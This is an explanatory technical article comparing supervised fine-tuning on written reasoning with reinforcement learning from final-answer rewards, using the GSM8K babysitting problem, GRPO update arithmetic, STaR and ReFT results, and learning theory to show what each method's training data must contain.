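# Fine-tuning on final-answer rewards instead of written reasoning: what the training data must contain and why it matters

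## Two kinds of training data for the same task

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. Developers first train the model on a huge, varied body of writing. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to make it better at a particular kind of task.

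A model usually does better on a task with several steps, such as working out a tax bill, if it writes out the steps before it gives the answer. These written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The two main ways to fine-tune a model on such tasks need different data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict each next token of an existing text. For a reasoning task, that text is a worked solution, which a person or another model must write first.

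The alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a number for how well it went (the reward), and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Here the model writes its own solution to a question, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on the steps leading to it. Training a model on its own attempts, with an automatic check of the result, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training data must include a correct answer to each question, but it doesn't need written solutions.

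### One problem, two records

GSM8K is a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *REFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one of them, about a babysitter named Weng, to illustrate a training method that combines SFT with an outcome reward. Here is the problem as a training record of each kind, with the wording slightly changed.

| Field | Record for SFT | Record for RLVR |
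|---|---|---|
| Question | Weng earns 12 dollars an hour for babysitting. Yesterday she babysat for 50 minutes. How much did she earn? | The same question |
| Reasoning trace | 12 dollars an hour is 12/60 = 0.20 dollars a minute. For 50 minutes that makes 0.20 × 50 = 10 dollars. | None |
| Answer | 10 | 10 |

The 10 in the right-hand column is the reference answer, the stored correct answer to the question. A program called the verifier compares it with the model's answer. An attempt (also called a "rollout") is one complete response that the model writes during training, including both the reasoning and the answer. An attempt that ends in 10 scores 1. If the model multiplies 12 by 50 without converting the minutes, the attempt ends in 600 and scores 0.

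Both records contain the number 10. In SFT, it ends the text that the model learns to reproduce, while in RLVR only the verifier receives it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, give compact definitions of both objectives. Write *x* for the question, *z* for a reasoning trace and *y* for a final answer, and put a star on anything that the training record supplies. The symbol π stands for the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to a text. For a single record, training then aims at the following:

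$$\text{SFT:}\quad \max_\theta \; \log \pi_\theta(z^{*}, y^{*} \mid x)$$

$$\text{RLVR:}\quad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y, y^{*})\big]$$

where *R* is 1 if *y* matches *y*\* and 0 otherwise, and the 𝔼 means an average over the attempts that the model writes. The SFT line contains *z*\*, a trace from the dataset. The RLVR line has only a plain *z*, which the model makes up for itself, and the reward does not depend on it at all. Any trace that ends in the right answer earns the full score.

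That matters because a problem usually has more than one correct solution. The trace in the table follows the solution that comes with GSM8K, as shown on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. It finds the pay per minute, then multiplies by 50. Luong and colleagues print a different trace for the same problem, which converts 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour and multiplies by the hourly rate. Both are correct and end in 10. A model trained on one of them by SFT learns to imitate that one. The RLVR record is the same for either solution, and would be the same if no one had ever written a solution down. The usual dataset has only one trace per question, and Luong and colleagues suspected that this limited how well SFT models performed.

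GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote this trace and the others in the paper's datasets, some in plain English and some as short Python programs whose output is the answer. For GSM8K, this produced 7,465 training records with English traces and 7,356 with Python traces, presumably because the model did not produce a usable trace of each kind for every question. The written reasoning in SFT data therefore need not be prose or human work, but it must exist before training starts.

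### Converting one record into the other

Deleting the reasoning trace from an SFT record turns it into an RLVR record, provided that a program can check the answer. Luong and colleagues' method does this within a single training run, using a dataset of question, trace and answer triplets. The model first trains briefly on the questions and traces with ordinary SFT. The reinforcement learning stage then uses only the questions and answers from the same triplets.

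A dataset on Hugging Face has the GSM8K problem above already converted for reward training. Its prompt is the question plus a request to think step by step and put the final answer after four hash signs. A separate field holds the reference answer, "10", and a label indicating that a rule does the scoring. The verifier needs the hash signs to find the final answer, because the model's response is free text that may contain several numbers. GSM8K's own solutions also end with four hash signs followed by the answer, which makes the reference answers easy to extract. The worked solution is still stored in a side field with other leftover data, but it isn't used when comparing final answers.

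There is no such shortcut from a final answer to written reasoning. Someone who has only "Weng, 50 minutes, 10 dollars" and wants to do SFT on reasoning must also get a reasoning trace. That is easy for babysitting wages, but it may be difficult or impossible for a hard diagnosis where the hospital's files contain the outcome and nobody recorded the thinking.

### The same difference in a commercial service

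Companies that sell fine-tuning to outside developers have built this distinction into their file formats. Each record is a list of messages labelled by role, where user messages are what the model receives and assistant messages are what it writes. For supervised data, Microsoft's *Prepare training data for fine-tuning* instructs developers to alternate user and assistant messages and to use the assistant messages to demonstrate the behaviour they want. The worked solution to the Weng problem would go in an assistant message.

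Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* requires the final message in each record to have the user role, so the messages end where the model is to start writing. Extra fields follow the messages. The developer chooses their names, and they hold values for a grader, Microsoft's word for whatever does the scoring. An older version of Microsoft's instructions contrasted this format with supervised fine-tuning, where the last message comes from the assistant.

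The user message in Microsoft's example record asks for arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 so that the result is 100. An extra field named "solution" holds a correct equation, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9 = 100, but the record doesn't explain how to find it. Other solutions exist. For example, a model could replace 1 + 2 + 3 with 1 × 2 × 3, since both equal 6. A grader that compares strings of characters would mark that answer wrong, while one that runs code to evaluate the equation would mark it right. Microsoft offers both types, as well as graders that measure how similar two texts are, graders that are themselves language models, and formulas for combining several scores. What the model learns therefore depends on the grader as well as the record, because the same question and reference answer can produce different rewards under different graders.

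Reinforcement fine-tuning, the name that Microsoft and OpenAI use for these services, is somewhat broader than RLVR because part of the reward can come from a language model's rating, which is less strict than an exact check. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers customers' questions about a company's security policy. The record contains a question ("Do you have a dedicated security team?"), a reference verdict of "yes" and a one-sentence reference explanation. Half of the score comes from an exact match on the verdict. The other half comes from a second language model, which rates the model's explanation between 0 and 1. The explanation is part of the finished answer the customer would see, so the developer still supplies no reasoning trace.

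Developers who use final-answer rewards don't have to write out solutions, but some of the effort this frees up goes into building the grader. In September 2025, when Microsoft announced general availability of the method for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, it advised customers to focus on building a robust grading system instead of labelling every possible output by hand.

As of December 2026, most commercial options for this kind of fine-tuning are closing. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The company's guide lists o4-mini as the only model for reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that model, including fine-tuned versions, to shut down on October 23, 2026. Together, these documents suggest that OpenAI no longer has a model available for reinforcement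 fine-tuning.

Microsoft's service is set to last longer. As of June 2026, it covered o4-mini and, by invitation only, GPT-5. Microsoft's schedule at the time had the base o4-mini model retiring on October 16, 2026, but allowed existing customers to continue training it until at least April 16, 2027. If Microsoft has kept to those dates, new customers can now use the service only if they are invited to train GPT-5. These changes don't affect the method itself, which needs only a model whose parameters the developer can change, a list of questions with reference answers, and a verifier.

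### A short history

The idea predates the commercial products. When OpenAI researchers released GSM8K in 2021, people had written its solutions, and fine-tuning on such solutions was the usual way to teach a model arithmetic reasoning. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a model writes its own rationales and then trains, by next-token prediction, on those that led to the right answer. In January 2024, Luong and colleagues introduced ReFT, which starts with a brief round of SFT and then trains the model using the outcome reward. It outperformed SFT alone when both methods trained on the same questions. Unlike the reinforcement learning then used for chatbots, ReFT needed no separate model to predict human preferences, because the dataset already contained the reference answers.

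The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name RLVR in November 2024, in its report on the Tulu 3 models. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that owed much of its ability to this kind of training, along with a related model, R1-Zero, trained without SFT. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues described SFT followed by RLVR as the prevailing approach to building reasoning models. They meant this partly as a criticism, because the initial round of SFT, known as a cold start, still requires reasoning traces, and RLVR is limited to subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

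Their complaint is a useful reminder that replacing written reasoning with a final-answer reward can have drawbacks. It leaves open what a dataset must contain once reasoning text is no longer required. A list of questions and answers may not be enough if some of the answers are wrong, if a program cannot check them, or if the model never gets any of the questions right. It also leaves open how the change affects the range of tasks that people can train a model on, and how well the trained model handles tasks that were not in the training data.

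## Why next-token training needs written reasoning

SFT compares a model's predictions with a fixed text, one token at a time. The comparison produces a number called the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. For a single record, Luong and colleagues define it in essentially this way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

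Here *x* is the question, and *a*₁ to *a*_L are the tokens of the target text, which is the reasoning trace followed by the answer. Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the question and all the earlier target tokens. This is the SFT objective from the previous section in full. It is a sum because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the log of a product is the sum of the logs.

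Suppose training on the record about Weng's babysitting has reached "12 dollars an hour is 12/60 =" and the next target token is 0.20. (In practice, the number would probably take up several tokens.) This position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives 0.20 a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the probability is only 0.05. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the target token at this and every other position, up to the marker that ends the text.

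Training on the target text doesn't push the model toward steps that the text leaves out. A careful person might check the answer by noting that 50 minutes is less than an hour, so Weng must have earned less than 12 dollars, but the trace doesn't include this check. The model may have learned to check its answers in earlier training, but this record makes a check slightly less likely here. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so making the model more likely to stop after "10" makes it less likely to write anything else there. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because during SFT the earlier tokens always come from the dataset. It sees a mistake and a correction only if the target text includes them.

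The loss also has no term for whether a step is correct. Suppose the trace had 12/60 = 0.25 and then 0.25 × 50 = 10. Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is still 10. SFT would raise the probability of 0.25 just as it would have raised the probability of 0.20.

### How much wrong steps matter

Recent experiments suggest that wrong steps lower final scores less than this might suggest. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted model-written solutions to mathematics problems into 22,222 with a correct final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, then trained separate copies of the same models on each set. On average, the copies trained only on solutions with wrong answers did almost as well as the others, both in mathematics and in other areas. One likely reason is that a long solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps and useful habits,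 such as breaking a problem into parts.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which models were trained on grade-school problems, each paired with the reasoning trace from an unrelated problem. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, but they never wrote a valid trace. Their irrelevant reasoning is expected, because the loss trains models to reproduce the traces they are given. The paper cautions that an invalid written trace doesn't prove that no useful reasoning happened inside the model.

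Someone who only wants correct answers to familiar problems may be able to tolerate invalid traces, but someone who needs to rely on the written steps, such as an accountant checking a tax calculation, can't. Even for models trained on valid traces, the gap between how often the answer was right and how often the trace was valid grew as problems became harder than those in training. More than half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because they misused the relationships in the problem.

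### Training on the bare answer

The loss doesn't require a reasoning trace. A developer can delete the trace and make "10" the whole target. The loss then sums over only one or two tokens, and training makes the model more likely to answer "10" without writing any reasoning first.

Going straight to the answer is a handicap on problems with several steps. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives it more tokens to compute with and a place to store intermediate results. Once it has written "0.20 dollars a minute", for example, it can use that figure in the next step. Without written steps, it must convert the minutes and multiply before it writes anything.

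Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same 200,000 pairs of questions and reference responses, which had no separate reasoning traces. SFT trained a model to produce the response directly. Their own method had the model write a trace first and rewarded traces that made the reference response more probable. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.0 on GSM8K after SFT and 76.0 after the best version of their method. On PopQA, which mostly tests factual recall, the scores were 30.3 and 31.0. The responses were complete replies rather than bare numbers, and some may have included working, so this isn't a pure test of training on final answers. An older experiment is closer to a pure test.

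### STaR: making the missing text

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with the same kind of data that RLVR uses and had a model write the missing reasoning. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was small even then. The method works as follows:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, typically ten, and have it write a trace and an answer for each training question.
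2. Keep the traces that end in the reference answer.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a trace that leads there. Keep the trace if it succeeds, but remove the hint from the record, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept, using ordinary SFT.
5. Repeat with the newly trained model writing the traces, until its performance stops improving.

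The hint in step 3 addresses a weakness of the simpler loop, which gives the model nothing to learn from on questions it can't solve. If the model gets 600 for the Weng problem, the hint that the answer is 10 can help it work backwards and find the missing conversion from minutes to hours.

The STaR paper compared its method with fine-tuning GPT-J on the answers alone. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and addition problems with numbers of up to five digits.

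| Test | SFT on answers alone | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Addition | 76.3% | 89.5% |

With the hints, STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, up from 68.8% without them. This almost matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, after training on answers alone. STaR had usable traces for only 86.7% of the training questions, while the answer-only models trained on all of them. On GSM8K, it had usable traces for just 28.7% of the training questions, and the hints made little difference to the score.

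Answer-only training still helped, raising GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA from 20.9%, about what guessing would achieve, to 60.0%. Without further training, GPT-J reached only 36.6% when prompted with examples of reasoning. Training on answers alone can therefore be worthwhile, but it fell well short of the possible improvement on all three tests.

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so a trace with two cancelling mistakes would pass. A random guess passes one time in five on a five-option question and half the time on a yes-or-no question. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's attempts more varied to collect more correct ones, but this also produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The method also needs a reasonably capable model to begin with. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

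### What the steps are worth in theory

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies, in a simplified setting, how much harder it is to learn from answers alone than from full reasoning. In this setting, an unknown rule reads a text and produces the next token. Applying the rule *T* times produces a chain of *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner sees example questions with either the whole chain or only the answer. In both cases, it is scored only on its final answers to new questions.

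The number of examples it needs depends on how varied the possible rules are. For tokens that can only be 0 or 1, a standard measure is the VC dimension, *D*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the available rules can produce every possible combination of outputs. For a given level of accuracy, and leaving out constants, the upper limits on the number of examples are:

$$\text{answers only:}\;\; D \cdot T \qquad\qquad \text{full chain:}\;\; D \cdot \log T$$

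With answers only, a chain ten times longer can therefore require ten times as many examples. Joshi and colleagues prove that some sets of rules do need this many. Each example with a visible chain shows the rule being applied *T* times, with the text so far as the input and the next token as the output. If the chain is hidden, the learner must allow for every chain that could have led to the answer, and the number of possible chains can double with each added step.

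Hiding the steps can also make learning much harder computationally. Joshi and colleagues study a rule that adds up recent tokens, each with its own weight, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Linear programming, a standard method, finds a suitable rule in a reasonable time when it is given full chains. No algorithm can do so in general from answers alone, assuming that certain well-studied problems, such as breaking RSA encryption, are as hard as cryptographers believe. Joshi and colleagues think this may be the greatest advantage of training on visible reasoning.

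Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) sharpened the result in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They showed that with full chains, the number of examples needn't grow with chain length if *D* is finite. With answers only, the number can grow at nearly any rate, from not at all to in proportion to chain length, depending on the set of rules.

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the learner fails if it gets any token in the chain wrong. This is closer to the SFT objective, because even a correct solution counts as a failure if it differs from the reference.

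The theory's answer-only learner differs from a model trained by SFT to write a bare answer because it can still look for a rule that works in many steps, though nobody shows it the steps. This makes it more like a model in RLVR, and the results make it look surprising that RLVR works at all. A plausible explanation is that a language model has already read a vast amount of written reasoning before fine-tuning, while the theory's learner starts from nothing. The theory also assumes that the visible chains come from one of the rules the learner is choosing between, which isn't true of solutions written by people.

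### Where the reasoning text comes from

Having people write solutions is expensive, and Zelikman and colleagues considered it infeasible for every interesting problem. Finished solutions also tend to omit the false starts and abandoned approaches that Hanneke and colleagues contrast with a master mathematician's polished proofs. A textbook solution to the Weng problem is unlikely to show someone multiplying 12 by 50, noticing that 600 dollars is absurd for 50 minutes of babysitting and starting again. Yet a model needs this sort of checking and backtracking on harder problems. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the exploratory thinking from model-written solutions and kept only the summaries, and most of the improvement in mathematics disappeared.

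Human writing can also be harder for the model to learn from. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on traces from a stronger model could work better than training on correct human solutions, even when the stronger model's final answers were wrong. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also helped. The paper's explanation is that text close to what the model would already write can be easier to learn from. Developers also need the owner's permission to use human solutions, and may need further consent if the solutions come from confidential files such as medical records.

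**A stronger model**, called the teacher, can write the reasoning traces. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. It is usually cheaper than paying people, and the traces can include checking and backtracking if the teacher writes them down. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used distillation to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. Each training example was a trajectory, a record of everything a model wrote, the commands it ran and what came back. The teacher was GLM-4.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Training on the final dataset of 100,000 trajectories raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B across seven tests of agents from 22.8% to 44.8%.

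A developer can't choose a teacher model by its leaderboard rank alone. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers by fine-tuning a smaller model on 10,000 trajectories from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the test tasks but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for the student of GLM-4.7.

The team also found that keeping only trajectories in which the teacher took at least five turns helped. Even with the total number of tokens held equal, students trained on these longer trajectories averaged 18.0%, against 14.5% for a random selection. None of the filters the team compared checked whether the teacher had completed the task.

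Finding a good recipe took a lot of computation. Each trial with 10,000 trajectories took 160 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips, and the team tested 95 sources of tasks, so this one choice took about 15,000 hours, not counting the computation the teacher used to write the trajectories. Raw trajectories often need cleaning as well. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports that even strong models repeated themselves, called tools that didn't exist and failed to try again after errors. The agent's developers used rules to filter and repair the data before SFT.

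A teacher with public weights is also easier to access. Some commercial services show only a summary of a model's reasoning, not the full trace. Some companies, including OpenAI, have also had terms of use that forbid customers from using model output to train competing models. A developer needs to check the current terms for any teacher, including one that is free to download.

**The model's own attempts.** The third option, called rejection sampling, is to generate many attempts with the model itself and keep only those that end in the reference answer. STaR without the hints is an early example. This method needs no outside author or teacher, so the developer needs rights only to the model, the questions and the reference answers. It mainly requires computation. Luong and colleagues generated 100 attempts for every training question, or roughly 750,000 solutions for GSM8K, and kept up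 to ten different correct ones per question. The resulting data has no solutions to questions the model never answers correctly, and it can contain only the kinds of reasoning that the model already produces.

### Rejection sampling blurs the line

Rejection sampling turns a dataset of questions and answers into a dataset for SFT. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes STaR as producing the reasoning through sampling and checking, so the original data doesn't need to contain any. The record for the Weng problem might begin with only the question and the number 10. After a few attempts, it would also contain a model-written trace that converts minutes to hours.

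Both SFT and RLVR can therefore be used whether or not a dataset includes reasoning text. They can start from the same questions, reference answers and verifier. SFT needs the reasoning text by the time it calculates the loss, but the model being trained can generate it.

The two methods can still give different results. Luong and colleagues compared rejection sampling followed by SFT with their own reinforcement learning method, ReFT, using the same training questions. They tested two models with reasoning in English and in Python, and averaged the scores over three sets of mathematics problems:

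| Model and form of reasoning | SFT on the original traces | SFT with rejection sampling | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, English | 51.8% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Galactica, Python | 64.5% | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| CodeLLAMA, English | 52.6% | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| CodeLLAMA, Python | 68.0% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

Rejection sampling achieved between a third and a half of ReFT's improvement over ordinary SFT. Part of the remaining gap may exist because this version of rejection sampling collected all its attempts before training, while ReFT kept generating new ones as the model changed. But a version that generated new attempts throughout training, and still discarded the wrong ones, also fell short of ReFT on average. Luong and colleagues also point to ReFT's limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point and its ability to learn from wrong attempts. For example, ReFT can use the attempt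 that ends in 600, which rejection sampling discards, to make similar attempts less likely.

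## How a reward for the final answer trains the reasoning before it

A reward for the final answer also changes the reasoning, because the model writes its answer after the trace and the answer depends on the trace. The RLVR record for the Weng problem doesn't include the step of converting minutes to hours, but traces that convert the minutes mostly end in 10, and traces that skip this step mostly end in 600. Training that makes 10 more likely therefore also makes the conversion more likely.

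The RLVR objective is the average reward over the model's own attempts. Since the reward is 1 or 0, this average is the pass rate, the share of attempts at a question that are correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the reasoning trace as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects the result but appears nowhere in the data. Let *f*(*z*) be the answer in which trace *z* ends. The pass rate is then:

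$$p_\theta(x) \;=\; \sum_{z \,:\, f(z) = y^{*}} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible trace that ends in the reference answer, including those that reach it through mistakes that cancel out. Making any of these traces more likely raises the sum.

Nobody could list all these traces, but the model can sample them. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters, works out as:

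$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \,\big]$$

The factor after *R* is the change that would make trace *z* more likely. SFT computes the same quantity for a solution from a dataset. RLVR computes it for traces the model has just written and multiplies it by the reward. A few attempts give a noisy estimate that is right on average. Any program that returns a number can serve as the verifier.

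A statistician would more often maximise the logarithm of the pass rate, where the pass rate is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient above divided by the pass rate. This multiplies the push from a question with a 1% pass rate by 100, and the push from one with a 50% pass rate by only 2, so hard questions count for much more. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that samples give no unbiased estimate of this gradient. It instead maximises a lower bound, which is the log of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer after writing a trace, averaged over traces. Most RLVR uses the plain pass rate, with some adjustments.

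### One GRPO update, step by step

A widely used algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.) Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with it. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the Weng problem and two of them end in 10:

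| Number of attempts | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Converts the minutes and multiplies correctly | 10 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Converts the minutes, then writes 0.20 × 50 = 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Multiplies 12 by 50 | 600 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the question. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
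2. The verifier scores each attempt. Here the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the question teaches the model nothing.)
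4. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the tokens of right attempts more likely and the tokens of wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.
5. A limit, known as clipping, stops any attempt from pushing the model too far in one round.
6. An optional penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

The last three steps all come from maximising one expression:

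$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid x)}$$

*G* is the size of the group, *o*ᵢ is attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the attempt's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. Clipping matters when developers make several updates from one batch of attempts. If *ε* is 0.2, a right attempt stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a wrong one stops once it has become 20% less likely. In practice, developers usually apply the limit to each token separately. Guo and colleagues report that a tight limit discards the training signal from many tokens, while a loose one can make training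 unstable. They set *ε* to 10 for one stage of DeepSeek-R1, which allows an elevenfold increase and puts no limit on decreases.

*D*_KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty's importance seems to depend on the setup. When Luong and colleagues set *β* to 0 in a test of ReFT, accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero. DeepSeek used a *β* of only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a full run. Training still worked in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which used no penalty and made one update per batch, so clipping had almost no effect.

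### One score for every token

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. GRPO doesn't solve this problem within a single attempt, because it gives every token the same advantage. In the table, the attempt that ends in 100 converts the minutes correctly but multiplies wrongly, and the update makes both steps less likely. If an attempt reached the right answer through two errors that cancelled out, the update would make both errors more likely.

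The method still works because it compares attempts. Of the eight attempts, the three that convert the minutes have advantages that add up to about +2.9, and the five that multiply 12 by 50 have advantages that add up to about −2.9. If all eight open with "Weng earns 12 dollars an hour", the pushes on that sentence cancel, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

The comparison is crude with so few attempts. If both right attempts happen to begin with "Okay" and none of the others do, "Okay" gets a total of about +3.5, more than the conversion gets. Such accidents should average out over thousands of questions, while converting units keeps helping on problems that need it.

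Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that ReFT used, tries to judge individual steps. It trains a second model, the "value model", to predict from the text so far what reward the attempt will eventually earn. If the prediction falls sharply after a certain step, that step gets more of the blame. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains why DeepSeek dropped the value model. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also hard to get right when the only reward comes at the end, especially in a long trace, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO. After tuning, PPO came close to GRPO, using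 the setting that relies least on the value model's predictions about later tokens.

### What the wrong attempts add

The previous section ended with ReFT beating SFT on filtered attempts and the suggestion that wrong attempts help. The mathematics is less clear-cut. Write *g*₊ for the average direction that makes the group's right attempts more likely, and *g*₋ for the average direction that makes its wrong attempts more likely. SFT on the right attempts moves the parameters along *g*₊. Before any clipping or penalty, a GRPO update on a group with a share *p* of right attempts moves them along:

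$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(g_{+} - g_{-}\big)$$

In the Weng example, the factor in front is 0.433. The update therefore combines a step of SFT on the correct attempts with a step away from the incorrect ones.

With an unlimited number of fresh attempts, however, *g*₋ would point exactly opposite to *g*₊. The probabilities of all possible traces add up to 1, so making right ones more likely already makes wrong ones less likely. Subtracting *g*₋ would then change only the size of the step. With eight attempts, subtracting *g*₋ also removes noise by cancelling what right and wrong attempts have in common, such as the opening sentence about Weng's wage. SFT on the two right attempts would make that sentence more likely along with everything else in them.

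Given this close relationship, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO is effectively repeated SFT on filtered attempts, since it spreads one reward evenly over the tokens. Some experiments support that view. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct attempts, was competitive with both GRPO and PPO. They traced GRPO's main advantage to discarding questions on which every attempt was wrong, and found that dividing by the standard deviation mattered less.

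Chaudhry found a much bigger difference in October 2026, in an experiment that gave both methods the same questions and the same verifier. Each synthetic problem required applying filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers, then computing a result such as the count, sum or median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. For the filtered data, the model generated 192 attempts at each question before training. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for each SFT dataset and used one untuned configuration for GRPO.

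| Training on 73 questions that the model sometimes solved | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| SFT on correct attempts | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of SFT, with new attempts each round | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO had more attempts to learn from on these questions, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of questions where the number of attempts was equal. In another run, a coin flip decided the reward and accuracy dropped to 47.7%, so the gains depended on a reward that tracked correctness.

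Taking new attempts from the improved model closed about 30% of the gap. The rest should not all be credited to the wrong attempts, because GRPO took new attempts 300 times and the repeated SFT only three. Keeping only correct attempts also tilts the data towards easy questions, which produce the most of them. In one of the other sets, about a third of the questions were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts came from them. GRPO made most of its gains on hard questions.

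The version of filtered SFT in which Luong and colleagues sampled new attempts at every step avoids stale data. For traces in English, it scored an average of 5.9 points lower than ReFT with CodeLLAMA, but less than half a point lower with Galactica. ReFT's drift penalty may explain part of the difference. Wrong attempts therefore probably help, but the benefit varies considerably between models and tasks, and few experiments isolate it.

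*No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) makes the same comparison for VALOR, the system it introduces for answering questions about the positions and sizes of objects in photographs. In VALOR, a language model, Qwen3-8B, writes a plan and a short Python program that calls other models to find objects and estimate depth. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 800 image-question pairs. For the comparison, they applied SFT to Qwen3-8B using outputs from VALOR's training that had scored at least 0.7 out of 1.

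| Test | SFT on high-scoring outputs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench (sizes and distances in three dimensions) | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| RoboSpatial (spatial relationships) | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 74.5% | 75.9% |

Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% on Omni3D-Bench without any of this training, so SFT barely helped there. But the test had only 100 questions, so GRPO's 5.7-point lead amounts to about six questions.

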